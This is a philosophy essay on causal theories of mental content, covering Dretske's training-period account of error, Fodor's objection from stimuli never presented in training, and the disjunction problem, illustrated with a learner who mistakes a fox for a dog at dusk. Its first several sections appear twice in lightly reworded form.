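# Causal theories of content and stimuli that were never presented in training

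## Causal theories of content, error and the training proposal

In the philosophy of mind, causal theories of content are accounts of what determines which thing a thought is about. They start from the idea that thoughts about dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in them to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor later developed the best-known versions.

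Causal theories of content have difficulty accounting for error. Suppose someone sees a fox in bad light and thinks "dog". The fox caused the thought, so a causal theory must explain why the thought isn't a true one about foxes. Dretske (1981) proposed that the causes at work while a person is learning a concept fix what the concept is about, so a fox that turns up later can cause an error. Fodor (1984) objected in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that a causal law also covers things the learner never met in training but would have responded to. The dispute is over whether these unpresented stimuli count and, if they do, what the concept is about.

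### Representation, tokening and content

A representation is an inner state or symbol that can be about something. The usual candidate is something physical, such as the firing of a particular set of neurons. Let R be the representation that a learner seems to have acquired for dogs. Whether R is really about dogs is the point at issue. R is a type, so it can occur many times, as the letter A can appear many times on a page. Each occurrence is a tokening. If R occurs when the learner sees a spaniel, and again ten minutes later when a terrier walks past, those are two tokenings of R.

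Content is what a representation is about, and it determines when a use of the representation is true or false. If a representation R is used in front of a fox, that use is false if R's content is dog and true if it is dog-or-fox, even though the fox, the light and the neurons could be exactly alike in both cases. So a theory of content has to give a reason for choosing one description over the other, beyond the fact that "dog" is the one we would naturally write down.

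One reason to look to causes is that resemblance, an older explanation of what a representation is about, fails. A dog resembles a picture of it just as the picture resembles the dog, but the dog doesn't represent the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is of Judy because she played the right role in producing it. Causation also picks out particular individuals. Fodor points out that if one tiger left these prints, then another tiger didn't, however alike the two may be.

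Causal theories also attract these philosophers because they try to explain content without presupposing it. People gave the sign "%" its meaning by agreeing on it, but not all thoughts can get their contents that way, because agreeing on anything takes thoughts that already have contents. Paul Grice's 1948 account of meaning, on which a speaker means something by intending an audience to recognise an intention, has the same limit. It explains the meaning of words by the contents of intentions but doesn't explain how intentions get their contents. Fodor therefore requires that, at a minimum, a theory complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words like "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". Otherwise the theory doesn't address the worry that aboutness has no place in the natural world.

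Causation passes this test, but it makes falsehood hard to explain. Smoke means fire, and spots mean measles, in the sense philosophers call natural meaning. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire in this sense, so nothing can naturally mean something false. The sentence "Colleen has measles", however, means that Colleen has measles whether she has them or not, and thoughts are like sentences in this respect. A causal theorist starts with something like natural meaning and has to explain how thoughts can have a kind of meaning that allows them to be false.

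### The causal formula

In its simplest form the theory fits on one line:

R expresses the property P if it is a law that Ps cause Rs.

The property that R expresses is R's content, so if it is a law that dogs cause Rs in this learner, R means dog. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, keeps Fodor's name for this view, the crude causal theory, and quotes a stricter wording from Fodor's 1987 book, on which all and only the instances of the property must cause the symbol as a matter of law. Foxes raise a problem for the "only", but Fodor thought the "all" was the worse problem, since many dogs never cause anything in the learner.

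Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, uses a thermometer to explain the difference between a law and an accident. The thermometer reads 72°F, which is the temperature of his room and also happens to be the temperature of somebody else's. If his own room had been colder, the reading would have been different, but a colder temperature in the other room would not have changed it. Statements like these, about what would have happened if things had been different, are called counterfactuals. Unlike a coincidence, a lawful (or "nomic") connection supports counterfactuals.

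The same goes for R. Suppose every dog the learner has met wore a collar, so collared dogs have caused every R she has had. A dog without a collar would still have caused R, so the law is about dogs and the collars are accidental. In Dretske's parallel case, all the spheres around happen to be plastic, but a neural state can still depend on a thing's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic.

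Much of the appeal of laws is that they cover cases that never came up. The learner has met perhaps forty dogs, but R ought to be about dogs in general, including dogs in Peru and dogs not yet born. A list of the forty doesn't obviously make R about all of those. A law extends to cases outside the list, which is an advantage when those cases are also dogs.

### The disjunction problem

Now a fox crosses the garden at dusk. The learner sees a brownish shape with a tail, and R occurs. We would ordinarily say that the learner has mistaken the fox for a dog, and a causal theorist will try to say the same.

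1. It is a law that dogs cause Rs in this learner. By the formula, R expresses dog.
2. The fox caused an R because of how foxes look in that light, and any fox in that light would have done the same. So it is also a law that foxes at dusk cause Rs.
3. By the same formula, R expresses fox-at-dusk. Nothing in the formula ranks the law about dogs above the law about foxes.
4. Behind every R there has been either a dog or a fox at dusk. R therefore correlates better with dog-or-fox-at-dusk than with either half alone. If content follows the best correlation, R's content is the whole disjunction.
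5. A fox at dusk satisfies that disjunction. So the tokening was true, and the learner made no mistake.

The same argument applies to any cause of R, not only foxes. Each cause produces R under some law, so if R's content includes whatever lawfully causes R, no use of R is false. Fodor calls the question of how false belief is possible Plato's problem. The difficulty of explaining why R means dog when foxes also cause it is known as the disjunction problem.

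The fourth step needs an assumption beyond the formula, because two laws give two properties and the step has to combine them into a single disjunctive content. Fodor explicitly assumes that, other things being equal, a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best. He describes this as a sort of "principle of charity" that comes with causal theories, and he thinks Dretske accepts it.

If the content of R expands to include foxes, it expands to include other causes of R too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a dose of LSD, a brain tumour, well-placed electrodes, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" as further things that could cause a dog representation. The pattern that a dog projects onto the retina is also a cause, since it comes between every seen dog and every R, and a combination of all these things hardly counts as a content.

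Cummins gives two objections to the reply that the fox is a fluke and only reliable causes should count. First, the connection becomes as reliable as one likes if the situation is described in enough detail (this fox, that hedge, ten minutes after sunset, a learner without her glasses). Second, some errors are reliable to begin with. A person who can't tell shrews from mice will take shrews for mice every time, so counting only reliable causes does not rule out his mistakes.

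A better reply is that only causes operating in normal conditions count, which rules out dusk and LSD. Stampe said roughly this about tree rings, which indicate a tree's age if the weather has been ordinary and insects haven't damaged the wood. The reply has two weaknesses. First, someone has to specify the normal conditions without defining them as those in which the learner gets it right, since getting it right is what the theory has to explain. The second weakness is less obvious and, I think, more serious for anyone tempted by the idea.

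## Causal theories of content, error and the training proposal

Causal theories of content, in the philosophy of mind, try to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. They start from the idea that thoughts about dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in them to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor later developed the best-known versions.

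Causal theories of content have difficulty explaining mistakes. If someone sees a fox in bad light and thinks "dog", the fox caused the thought, so the theory has to explain why the thought isn't about foxes, and true. Dretske (1981) answered that the causes at work while a person is learning a concept determine what the concept is about, so a fox that turns up later can cause an error. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, objected that a causal law also covers things the learner never met in training but would have responded to. The dispute is over whether these unpresented stimuli help determine content and, if they do, what the learner's thought is about.

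### Representation, tokening and content

A representation is an inner state or symbol that can be about something. The usual candidate is something physical, such as the firing of a particular set of neurons. Let R be the representation that one learner seems to have picked up for dogs. Whether R really is about dogs is the point at issue. R is a type that can occur many times, as the letter A can on a page, and each occurrence is a tokening. If R occurs when the learner sees a spaniel, and again ten minutes later when a terrier walks past, those are two tokenings of R.

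The content of a representation R is what R is about, and it determines when a use of R is true or false. A tokening of R in front of a fox is false if R's content is dog but true if it is dog-or-fox, and the fox, the light and the neurons could be exactly alike in both cases. So a theory of content has to give a reason for choosing one description over the other, besides the fact that "dog" is the one we would naturally write down.

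One reason to look to causes is that resemblance, an older answer, can't explain what a representation is about. If a picture resembles a dog, the dog also resembles the picture, but the dog doesn't represent the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is of Judy because she had the right part in producing it. Causation also distinguishes between particular things that are alike. Fodor points out that if one tiger left these prints, another tiger didn't, however similar the two may be.

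Causes also suit these philosophers because they want to explain content without presupposing it. People gave the sign "%" its meaning by agreeing on it, but thoughts can't all get their contents that way, because agreeing on anything takes thoughts that already have contents. Paul Grice's 1948 account of meaning, on which a speaker means something by intending an audience to recognise an intention, explains the meaning of words by the contents of intentions but doesn't explain how intentions get their contents. Fodor therefore requires, at minimum, that a theory complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words like "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". Otherwise the theory would not address the worry that aboutness has no place in the natural world.

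Causation passes this test, but it makes error difficult to explain. In one sense of "means", smoke means fire and spots mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it leaves no room for falsehood, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles", however, means that Colleen has measles whether or not she does, and thoughts are like sentences in this respect. A causal theorist starts from something like natural meaning and has to explain how a thought can be false.

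### The causal formula

In its simplest form the theory fits on one line:

R expresses the property P if it is a law that Ps cause Rs.

The property that R expresses is R's content, so if it is a law that dogs cause Rs in this learner, R means dog. In *Covariance II*, Cummins keeps Fodor's name for this view, the crude causal theory, and quotes a stricter wording from Fodor's 1987 book, which requires it to be a law that all and only instances of the property cause the symbol. The "all" is a problem because many dogs never cause anything in the learner, and the "only" is a problem because foxes can cause Rs too. Fodor thought the problem with "all" was worse.

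A lawful, or nomic, connection differs from a coincidence because it supports counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains the difference with a thermometer that reads 72°F. His room is at 72°F and, by coincidence, so is somebody else's, so the reading matches both. But if his own room had been colder, the thermometer would have read something else, whereas if the other room had been colder, it would still have read 72°F.

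The same goes for R. Suppose every dog the learner has met wore a collar, so that collared dogs have caused every R she has had. A dog without a collar would also have caused R, so the law connects R to dogs, and the collars are an accident. Dretske has a parallel case in which all the spheres around happen to be plastic, but a neural state can depend on a thing's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic.

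Much of the appeal of laws is that they cover cases that never came up. The learner has met perhaps forty dogs, but R ought to be about dogs in general, including dogs in Peru and dogs not yet born. A list of the forty doesn't obviously give R that content, whereas a law does. This wider coverage is helpful when the new cases are also dogs.

### The disjunction problem

Now a fox crosses the garden at dusk. The learner sees a brownish shape with a tail, and R occurs. Most people would say the learner has mistaken the fox for a dog.

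1. It is a law that dogs cause Rs in this learner. By the formula, R expresses dog.
2. The fox caused an R because of how foxes look in that light, and any fox in that light would have done the same. So it is also a law that foxes at dusk cause Rs.
3. By the same formula, R expresses fox-at-dusk. Nothing in the formula ranks the law about dogs above the law about foxes.
4. Behind every R there has been either a dog or a fox at dusk. R therefore correlates better with dog-or-fox-at-dusk than with either half alone. If content follows the best correlation, R's content is the whole disjunction.
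5. A fox at dusk satisfies that disjunction. So the tokening was true, and the learner made no mistake.

The same argument applies to any cause of R, not just foxes. Each cause produces R under some law, so if R's content includes whatever lawfully causes it, no use of R is ever false. Fodor traces the question of how false belief is possible back to Plato. The modern version, the difficulty of saying why R means dog when foxes cause it too, is called the disjunction problem.

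Step 4 needs an assumption beyond the formula, because two laws give two properties and something has to combine them into a single disjunctive content. Fodor explicitly assumes that, other things being equal, a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best. He describes this as a sort of "principle of charity" that comes with causal theories, and he thinks Dretske accepts it.

If R's content includes foxes because they can cause R, it must also include R's other possible causes, and the result would hardly count as content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a dose of LSD, a brain tumour, well-placed electrodes, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" as other things that could cause a dog representation. Another cause is the pattern a dog produces on the retina, which comes between every seen dog and the R that follows.

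Cummins gives two arguments against dismissing the fox as a fluke and counting only reliable causes. First, the connection becomes as reliable as one likes if the situation is described in enough detail (this fox, that hedge, ten minutes after sunset). Second, some errors are reliable even without that detail. A person who can't tell shrews from mice will take shrews for mice every time, and a theory that allows only for occasional mistakes can't explain his.

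A better reply is that only causes operating in normal conditions count, which excludes dusk and LSD. Stampe said roughly this about tree rings, which give a tree's age provided the weather is ordinary and insects haven't damaged the wood. But someone then has to say which conditions are normal without defining them as those in which the learner gets it right, since getting it right is what the theory has to explain. Even if that can be done, R might mean dog in good light and dog-or-fox in bad light. Fodor insists that a theorist needs some reason to carry the content over from the good cases to the bad ones. Dretske's proposal is partly an attempt to give one.

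### Information

Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) takes its starting point from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon developed to measure how much information a channel can carry. Engineers care about averages. Dretske wanted to know which information a particular signal carries, and that can't be averaged: there is no mean, as he remarks, of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. What he kept from Shannon was the idea of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. His definition is this:

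A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing at the source, F is some property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given that reading, is 1. The definition includes k because background knowledge changes what the receiver can learn from a signal. If you already know that your opponent's knight must have moved to one of two squares, because his own pieces occupy the others, then a signal that it is not on one carries the information that it is on the other.

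Dretske gives three reasons why a signal must raise the probability to 1, and not just 0.95, to carry information. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (at 0.91) and the information that s is G (also at 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, since the probability of both together may be below 0.9. Second, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C ought to carry the information that A. With a threshold below 1, this can fail even when each link meets the threshold. Third, information ought to be enough for knowledge, and a high probability is not. If you draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know on that basis that it is red.

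It follows that there is no such thing as false information. Dretske accepts this, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so belief can't simply be information.

The causal formula also goes from dogs to Rs, whereas Dretske's condition goes from the signal back to the source, so that given an R, there must be a dog. This makes the fox more damaging. Suppose dogs cause 95 of every 100 Rs and foxes cause the other 5. Given an R, the probability of a dog is 0.95, so R doesn't carry the information that there is a dog. Nor does it carry separate information about foxes. It carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, since only that has a probability of 1. On this account, no separate principle of charity is needed to produce the disjunction.

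Dretske holds that anyone who measures the flow of information treats some conditions as fixed and gives their failure a probability of 0. Someone reading a voltmeter, for example, assumes that its spring hasn't weakened and that no prankster has tampered with the wires. If every logical possibility counted, nothing would carry information, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if air molecules counted as things. Dretske concedes that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what one holds fixed. This concession matters later, when the question is which look-alikes to take seriously.

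Any signal that carries the information that something is a dog also carries the information that it is a mammal, an animal, and not a teapot. Dretske says that these further pieces of information are nested in the first. The account therefore needs a way to pick out which piece is R's content. In *Sensation and Perception*, a reprinted part of the book, Dretske (1981) defines a privileged one. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form when it carries no further information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. The digital information is thus the most specific information the signal carries about s. The signal carries everything less specific in analog form.

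Dretske's example is a cup of coffee. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it too, but along with how much coffee there is, how dark it is, and the size and shape of the cup. Seeing is like the photograph, while believing is like the sentence. To get from seeing to believing, a system has to discard information. Dretske also imagines a speedometer with 100 possible readings connected to a box that plays one of four tones. At 43 mph the box plays its third tone, as it does anywhere from 25 to 49. The reading carries about 6.6 bits and the tone carries 2. Losing that information lets the system classify speeds, so that 32 mph and 43 mph now count as the same.

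A child learning to recognise daffodils is like someone building such a box. She may already see daffodils better than her short-sighted teacher does. The information that they are daffodils reaches her eyes mixed with other information about them, and she has to learn to extract it. Similarly, the aim of learning to recognise dogs is to develop an inner state that occurs when the information that something is a dog arrives, and that carries no more specific information about the animal, such as its breed, colour or collar.

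### Training and error

So far R is incapable of error, since information can't be false. Fodor quotes the passage, from pages 194 and 195 of the 1981 book, in which Dretske tries to allow for error. Dretske writes that in the learning situation, the signals must have "an intensity, a strength" great enough to deliver the required information to the pupil. This is how the pupil develops an inner structure sensitive to the information that s is F. But once she has the structure, signals that lack the information can set it off, producing a tokening with a false content.

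The strength of a signal here depends on what it rules out. Suppose the lessons take place at noon with the dogs a few feet away. Light from a spaniel at that distance carries the information that the thing is a dog, because nothing else around would look like that. The teacher also shows the pupil animals that aren't dogs and gives her feedback, and in time she responds only to the dogs. An inner structure, R, has developed in her to carry the information that something is a dog, and R's content is dog.

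Some weeks after the lessons end, the fox comes through the garden at dusk, sixty yards away. The light from it carries much less information, perhaps only that a medium-sized four-legged animal is there, but that is enough to trigger R. This R has the content dog because it is a token of the type that the lessons shaped, and it is false because no dog is there. Dretske's own example is a child who has learned what a bird is, sees an airplane, and says "bird".

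A weak signal can also produce a true belief. A spaniel at sixty yards in the same dusk would also have set off R, and that tokening would have been true. It would not have been knowledge, because for Dretske knowledge is belief caused by information, and the signal didn't carry the information that the animal was a dog. His account therefore distinguishes what caused this R, what information the signal carried, and what R means, which the crude formula treats as the same thing.

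To explain how R can keep its meaning when the information is missing, Dretske compares it to a symbol on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. A careless mapmaker can put blue ink where there is only sand, and the patch still means water, which is why the map is wrong. The type has a job and this instance of it has failed to do the job. Nobody assigned R a job by convention, but Dretske thinks learning does for R what the mapmakers did for the ink. This is an answer to the question that the appeal to normal conditions left open. R means dog at dusk because it is the same type of state at dusk as at noon, and the type got its meaning during the lessons. (Dretske later built a whole theory on the idea that inner states acquire functions.)

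Dretske also asks why a child who has learned about water doesn't have a concept of oxygen instead. All water contains oxygen atoms, and this is no accident, so every signal that taught her about water also carried the information that oxygen was present. He replies that the content of her concept depends on which properties of the signals caused her response, and that one can find this out by testing her on rust and air, which both contain oxygen but which she won't call water. This answer is good and also interesting coming from him, because he settles what the child learned by how she would respond to things that need not have appeared in her lessons.

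Fodor and Cummins both object to the training period. Fodor doubts that there is a principled line between learning a symbol and using it once learned. Children go on misusing words and being corrected for years, and a line that separates truth from falsehood should not be arbitrary. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Dretske could stipulate that only error-free stretches count as learning, but then there may turn out to be no learning. Both critics also note that the proposal covers only learned representations. If some representations are innate, they had no training period, and it is unclear how they could ever be false.

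These are real problems, though a defender can probably accept them for now. Many useful distinctions have unclear boundaries, and a theory of learned concepts would be worth having even if innate ones needed a different theory. Fodor describes his complaints as limbering up for the objection from unpresented stimuli.

### Look-alikes

Dretske had a view about one kind of thing a learner could have met but didn't. The example goes back to Putnam (1973), who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid people there call "water" is not H2O. It has a long, complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water.

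In Putnam's story each planet has its own liquid, but Dretske considers a planet that has both H2O and XYZ. Someone there learns the concept water entirely from samples of XYZ. According to Fodor, who cites a paper of Dretske's on belief from the same period as the book, Dretske holds that when she believes something is water, she believes it is either H2O or XYZ. H2O caused none of her tokenings in training, but it is part of the content because it would have caused them if it had been there.

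The 1981 definition of information leads to the same verdict. The lessons could deliver the information that the stuff was XYZ only if the probability of XYZ, given how it looked and tasted, was 1. It was less than 1, because the planet's rivers also contained H2O, which looked and tasted the same. The most specific information the pupil could have received about the liquid was that it was either XYZ or H2O. Dretske reasons the same way about people. If Jimmy has a twin brother, Johnny, who could have been the one coming through the door, then seeing Jimmy come in doesn't give you the information that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny never comes home.

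If the H2O is in another galaxy, Dretske can count it among the possibilities that an observer treats as having probability 0, and the learner's concept is then of XYZ alone. He can't do this if the H2O is in the next valley. The content changes somewhere between those distances, so the "arbitrary or pragmatic element" that he allowed into information now partly determines what the learner is thinking about. It is odd for the content of a thought to depend on that, though it may be less odd than saying that she has a concept of XYZ which she would apply to H2O all her life without any sign of trouble.

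A fox seen close up at noon doesn't look like a dog, so the lessons could deliver information that ruled foxes out. No ordinary lesson could have ruled out H2O on that planet. Dretske can therefore try to exclude foxes from one content while including H2O in the other. But the pupil never saw a fox at dusk during her lessons, and she would have produced an R if she had. Fodor's objection starts from that counterfactual.

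## Fodor's argument that unpresented stimuli count

Suppose no fox comes near the pupil during her lessons, and dogs cause every R she produces. Some weeks after the lessons end, a fox crosses the garden at dusk and she produces an R, which Dretske wants to call false. Fodor asks what would have happened if a fox had crossed the garden at dusk during the training. Presumably she would have produced an R then too. If R's content depends on what would have caused R in training as well as on what did, then the training connected R with foxes as much as with dogs, so R means dog-or-fox and she has made no mistake.

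Fodor made this argument in a 1984 essay and again, in a different form, in a 1990 chapter, "A Theory of Content, I". The 1990 book also reprints the 1984 essay.

### The 1984 version

Fodor calls a tokening "wild" when something other than what the symbol represents has caused it. Causal theorists generally want mistakes to be wild tokenings, and on Dretske's proposal the wild ones come after training. Fodor grants him a lot. He supposes that the learning is free of error, that it produces a genuine law, and that it has a definite end, when a whistle blows. With the fox in place of his letters, the argument goes like this:

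1. During training, dogs and only dogs cause Rs, and it is a law that dogs cause them.
2. After training, a fox at dusk causes an R.
3. If a fox at dusk had turned up during training, it would have caused an R then.
4. R's content depends on a lawful correlation, and a lawful correlation includes what would have caused R in training along with what did.
5. So the correlation that training established is between R and dog-or-fox.
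6. Other things being equal, a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best.
7. So R means dog-or-fox, and the R that the fox caused after training is true.

Dretske can't deny the second premise, because it describes the mistake he is trying to explain. Fodor derives the third premise from it. If a fox at dusk is enough to cause an R after the whistle, it would presumably have been enough before. Fodor adds that he could stipulate this instead. He could, but that would show only that the theory gives the wrong result for one stimulus that fits the description. To show that the theory makes error impossible, he needs the presumption to hold for everything that might later cause an R.

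A fox that causes R after training might not have caused it earlier, because the pupil changes as she learns. In her first week she may hardly call anything a dog, so a fox would have got no response from her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, she sees the fox just before she "graduates", which avoids this difficulty. Very little about her changes between then and the following week, so it is hard to see why a fox would cause R at one time and not the other.

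But some mistakes come much later. Suppose that at seventy, with cataracts, she takes a postman's bag for a dog. No bag would have caused an R in her when she was six. Fodor could make the cataracts part of the stimulus and ask what a bag seen through cataracts would have done during her training. But those lessons would have been very unlike the ones she had, and it is no longer obvious that the answer should matter to what she learned. The argument is strongest for mistakes she was already liable to make when the lessons ended, such as the one about the fox.

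Fodor's argument depends most on the fourth premise, which he thinks Dretske has already accepted. His evidence is the learner on the planet with two liquids, whose concept covers H2O although only XYZ ever caused it. Fodor describes this as charity "in a rather strong form". Dretske also settled what the child had learned about water by asking how she would respond to rust and air, so he can hardly say that counterfactuals never count. Other philosophers can say this and count only actual causes. But the two-liquids case is special, because no ordinary lesson there could have told the liquids apart. It shows that Dretske counts some unpresented stimuli, but Fodor doesn't ask whether Dretske has to count all of them.

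The Encyclopedia's conclusion is a little weaker than Fodor's. It says that we might just as well describe the pupil as having learned fox-or-dog, whereas Fodor's sixth premise favours the disjunction. Without that premise, his argument would still be a problem for a theory of content, which has to give some reason for preferring "dog" to fox-or-dog.

### How a fox that never came can matter

Just before he turns to Dretske, Fodor says that a picture can resemble something merely possible, which is why there can be pictures of unicorns. But no symbol, he says, can be the effect of something merely possible. This seems to rule out his whole argument that unpresented stimuli count. The Thursday fox was merely possible. It never came into the garden, so it never caused an R, yet it is supposed to help determine what R means.

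The remark is about individual tokenings. Every R the pupil has produced had an actual cause, and the Thursday fox wasn't one of them. The causal formula, however, is about laws, and a law can hold even when nothing happens that falls under it. The law that salt dissolves in water, for example, holds for salt in a sealed jar. In the same way, the pupil's eyes and brain were in a state on the Thursday evening in which a fox at dusk would have caused an R. That state was actual, so the formula doesn't require anything merely possible to be a cause.

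Fodor's 1990 view of laws fits this. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as holding that truths about lawful relations between properties are deeper than counterfactual truths about individuals. On that ordering, the law determines R's content, and the story about the Thursday fox is a way of finding out what the law is. (Fodor adds that one can know a law holds without having much idea which counterfactuals it makes true, so it is a further question whether the law about dogs really settles anything about the fox.)

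Laws also seemed to let the theory allow for error, because it can be a law that dogs cause Rs even when no dog is nearby. The law about foxes rules out error again. Fodor complains that causal theorists use everything that would cause an R, actual or possible, to determine what R represents, which leaves nothing to determine whether a given R is true.

Fodor also describes Dretske's conditions on content as "intensional" (with an s), meaning that they depend on which properties are involved, not just on which individual things have them. In the lessons, "dog" and "dog with a collar" applied to exactly the same animals, but the laws involving the two properties are different.

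In the same essay, Fodor himself worries that a counterfactual is not enough to determine what a thought is about. He raises the worry when discussing Stampe's suggestion that a representation is of whatever you could come to know about from it if it were faithful. Fodor asks how this bare counterfactual could make a portrait of Chairman Mao a picture of Mao. He thinks instead that you could learn about Mao from a faithful portrait because it is a portrait of Mao.

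Fodor can use the counterfactual about the fox without arguing in a circle. Stampe's counterfactual has representation built into it, because "faithful" is a word for getting something right. Fodor's couldn't explain what R covers if the pupil would have produced an R on the Thursday because R already covered foxes. But it is true because of how foxes look at dusk and how the pupil's visual system works, and one can describe both without mentioning what R means.

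### The 1990 dilemma

By 1990 Fodor was treating Dretske's proposal as one instance of a general strategy. Rønning describes it as dividing situations into two types. In type I situations only the right things cause the symbol, and these situations give it its meaning. In type II situations the symbol already has its meaning, and other things can cause it, in which case it is false. For Dretske, the lessons are the type I situations.

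Fodor now starts from the fact that lessons are finite. However long they go on, there will be indefinitely many kinds of thing that the pupil never meets. Rønning finds a dilemma here. He tells it with a cat on a dark night, but it works as well with the fox:

1. The Rs that the pupil produced in training situations, together with the Rs that she would have produced in them, determine which property R expresses.
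2. Training is finite, so many kinds of thing never turn up in it, and foxes are among them.
3. Either a fox in training would have caused an R or it would not.
4. If it would, R expresses dog-or-fox, and an R that a fox causes later is true.
5. If it would not, there is no reason to think that a fox could cause an R later. The same goes for anything else that isn't a dog. So only dogs ever cause Rs, and every R is true.
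6. Either way, no R is false.

Rønning considers this fatal to Dretske's proposal. The main change since 1984 is in the fifth premise. The earlier argument assumed that the fox would have caused an R in training. The new one is supposed to defeat Dretske's proposal whether or not he accepts that assumption.

The starting point has also changed, and two arguments are easy to confuse here. Forty dogs are consistent with the content dog, but also with dog-or-fox and dog-or-wombat, whatever a fox or a wombat would have caused. This shows that the actual causes don't settle R's content, not that the content is disjunctive. Rønning comes close to confusing the two when he says that we can't be sure the student means only dog. The dispute is over what makes it true that she means dog, and there could be a fact about what she means even if someone were completely unsure of it.

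Counterfactuals about unpresented stimuli narrow down what R could mean. If a wombat would not have caused an R, even at dusk, then R doesn't mean dog-or-wombat. A fox at dusk would have caused one, so R could still mean dog-or-fox. Anyone who discards the counterfactuals to rule out dog-or-fox needs another way to rule out dog-or-wombat.

The wording also differs. In 1984 Fodor asked what would have happened if the stimulus had occurred during the training *period*, while the 1990 passage that Rønning quotes is about tokenings in training *situations*. Thursday evening is in the training period, but it may not be a training situation, because the lessons take place at noon, with the animals a few feet away.

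### Lessons in good light

A fox that would not have caused an R in training might cause one later because it is darker, so the fifth premise is wrong that there is no reason to think it could. Similarly, a machine that sorts coins by means of a lens might reject every foreign coin when the lens is clean but accept some after a month of dust. The fact that it would have rejected those coins on the day of the test clearly doesn't show that it can't accept them a month later.

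The premise also falsely implies that a few weeks of successful lessons would make the pupil unable to mistake anything for a dog for the rest of her life. All learners, including those who did very well in their lessons, can still make such mistakes.

So Dretske can say that the lessons took place in good conditions and the mistake in poor ones. A fox a few feet away at noon would not have caused an R, though one sixty yards away at dusk does. He can then count every counterfactual about the conditions of the lessons, and R still correlates only with dogs. His account already included this condition, since in the passage that Fodor quotes from Dretske's book, the teacher takes care to provide strong signals.

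The same reply works against the 1984 version. Dretske can grant that a fox on the Thursday evening would have caused an R, and call it a mistake that came before the lessons were over. This seems natural, because a child halfway through learning about dogs can make a mistake in the dark, and her parents wouldn't conclude that "dog" now means something else to her.

The reply only helps with mistakes that good conditions would have prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists wolves, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs among the things a person might confuse with dogs. Suppose a wolf would have caused an R even at noon, from three feet away. Then good light makes no difference, and by the fourth premise R means dog-or-wolf. The Encyclopedia suggests that someone who mixes up foxes and dogs even in normal viewing conditions may have no representation of dogs at all, only one of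 the family Canidae. That may be acceptable for foxes and wolves, but it is harder to accept for a very good papier-mâché dog, because it belongs to no family of animals.

For the fox at dusk, though, the reply defeats the fifth premise as it stands. Fodor could have answered with his 1984 objection to Stampe's normal conditions, which was that a theorist needs a reason to assume that R has the same content in bad light as in good light.

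Fodor describes an insect that bores into a tree and leaves marks that, for the sake of argument, count as rings. These rings would have represented the tree's age if conditions had been normal, but it doesn't follow that they actually do. They might equally represent what the insect has done, and Fodor remarks that its tooth marks are visible up close.

In the same way, a causal theorist could say that R means dog at noon and dog-or-fox at dusk. The Encyclopedia describes another possibility, that R always means something like dog-in-good-light, with the good conditions as part of the content. The table lists these with the two contents already in dispute.

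| Content assigned to R | R at a dog at noon | R at a dog at dusk | R at a fox at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, in any light | True | True | False |
| Dog at noon, dog-or-fox at dusk | True | True | True |
| Dog-in-good-light, in any light | True | False | False |
| Dog-or-fox, in any light | True | True | True |

The causes of R are the same in every row, but only the first row matches the verdicts people would ordinarily give. In the third, the pupil counts as wrong about a real spaniel because the sun has gone down. That verdict is absurd, but a theorist also has to be able to explain why it is wrong.

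There is a good case against letting R change its content with the light. Suppose the pupil sees one dog at noon and another at dusk, and concludes that she has seen two dogs today. If R changed its meaning in between, she would be equivocating, like someone who concludes that a man owns two bats because he has a cricket bat and a pet bat. But nothing is wrong with her reasoning. Fodor could agree, since he doesn't believe that R's content changes at sunset. He objects that a causal theory gives no reason why it shouldn't, and that an appeal to the pupil's reasoning brings in facts about how her thoughts are connected, which the causal formula leaves out.

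Dretske does point out that the R at dusk is a token of the same type as the R at noon. This alone doesn't show that they have the same content, because a type can have different contents in different circumstances. People in London and Chicago, for example, use the word "football" for different games. Dretske's comparison with blue ink on a map adds that the ink has the same function wherever it appears. Fodor agrees that a function would solve the problem, since wild tokens and normal ones could then share it. But then the function, and not the good light, explains why the R at dusk has the same content as the R at noon, and the function needs its own account.

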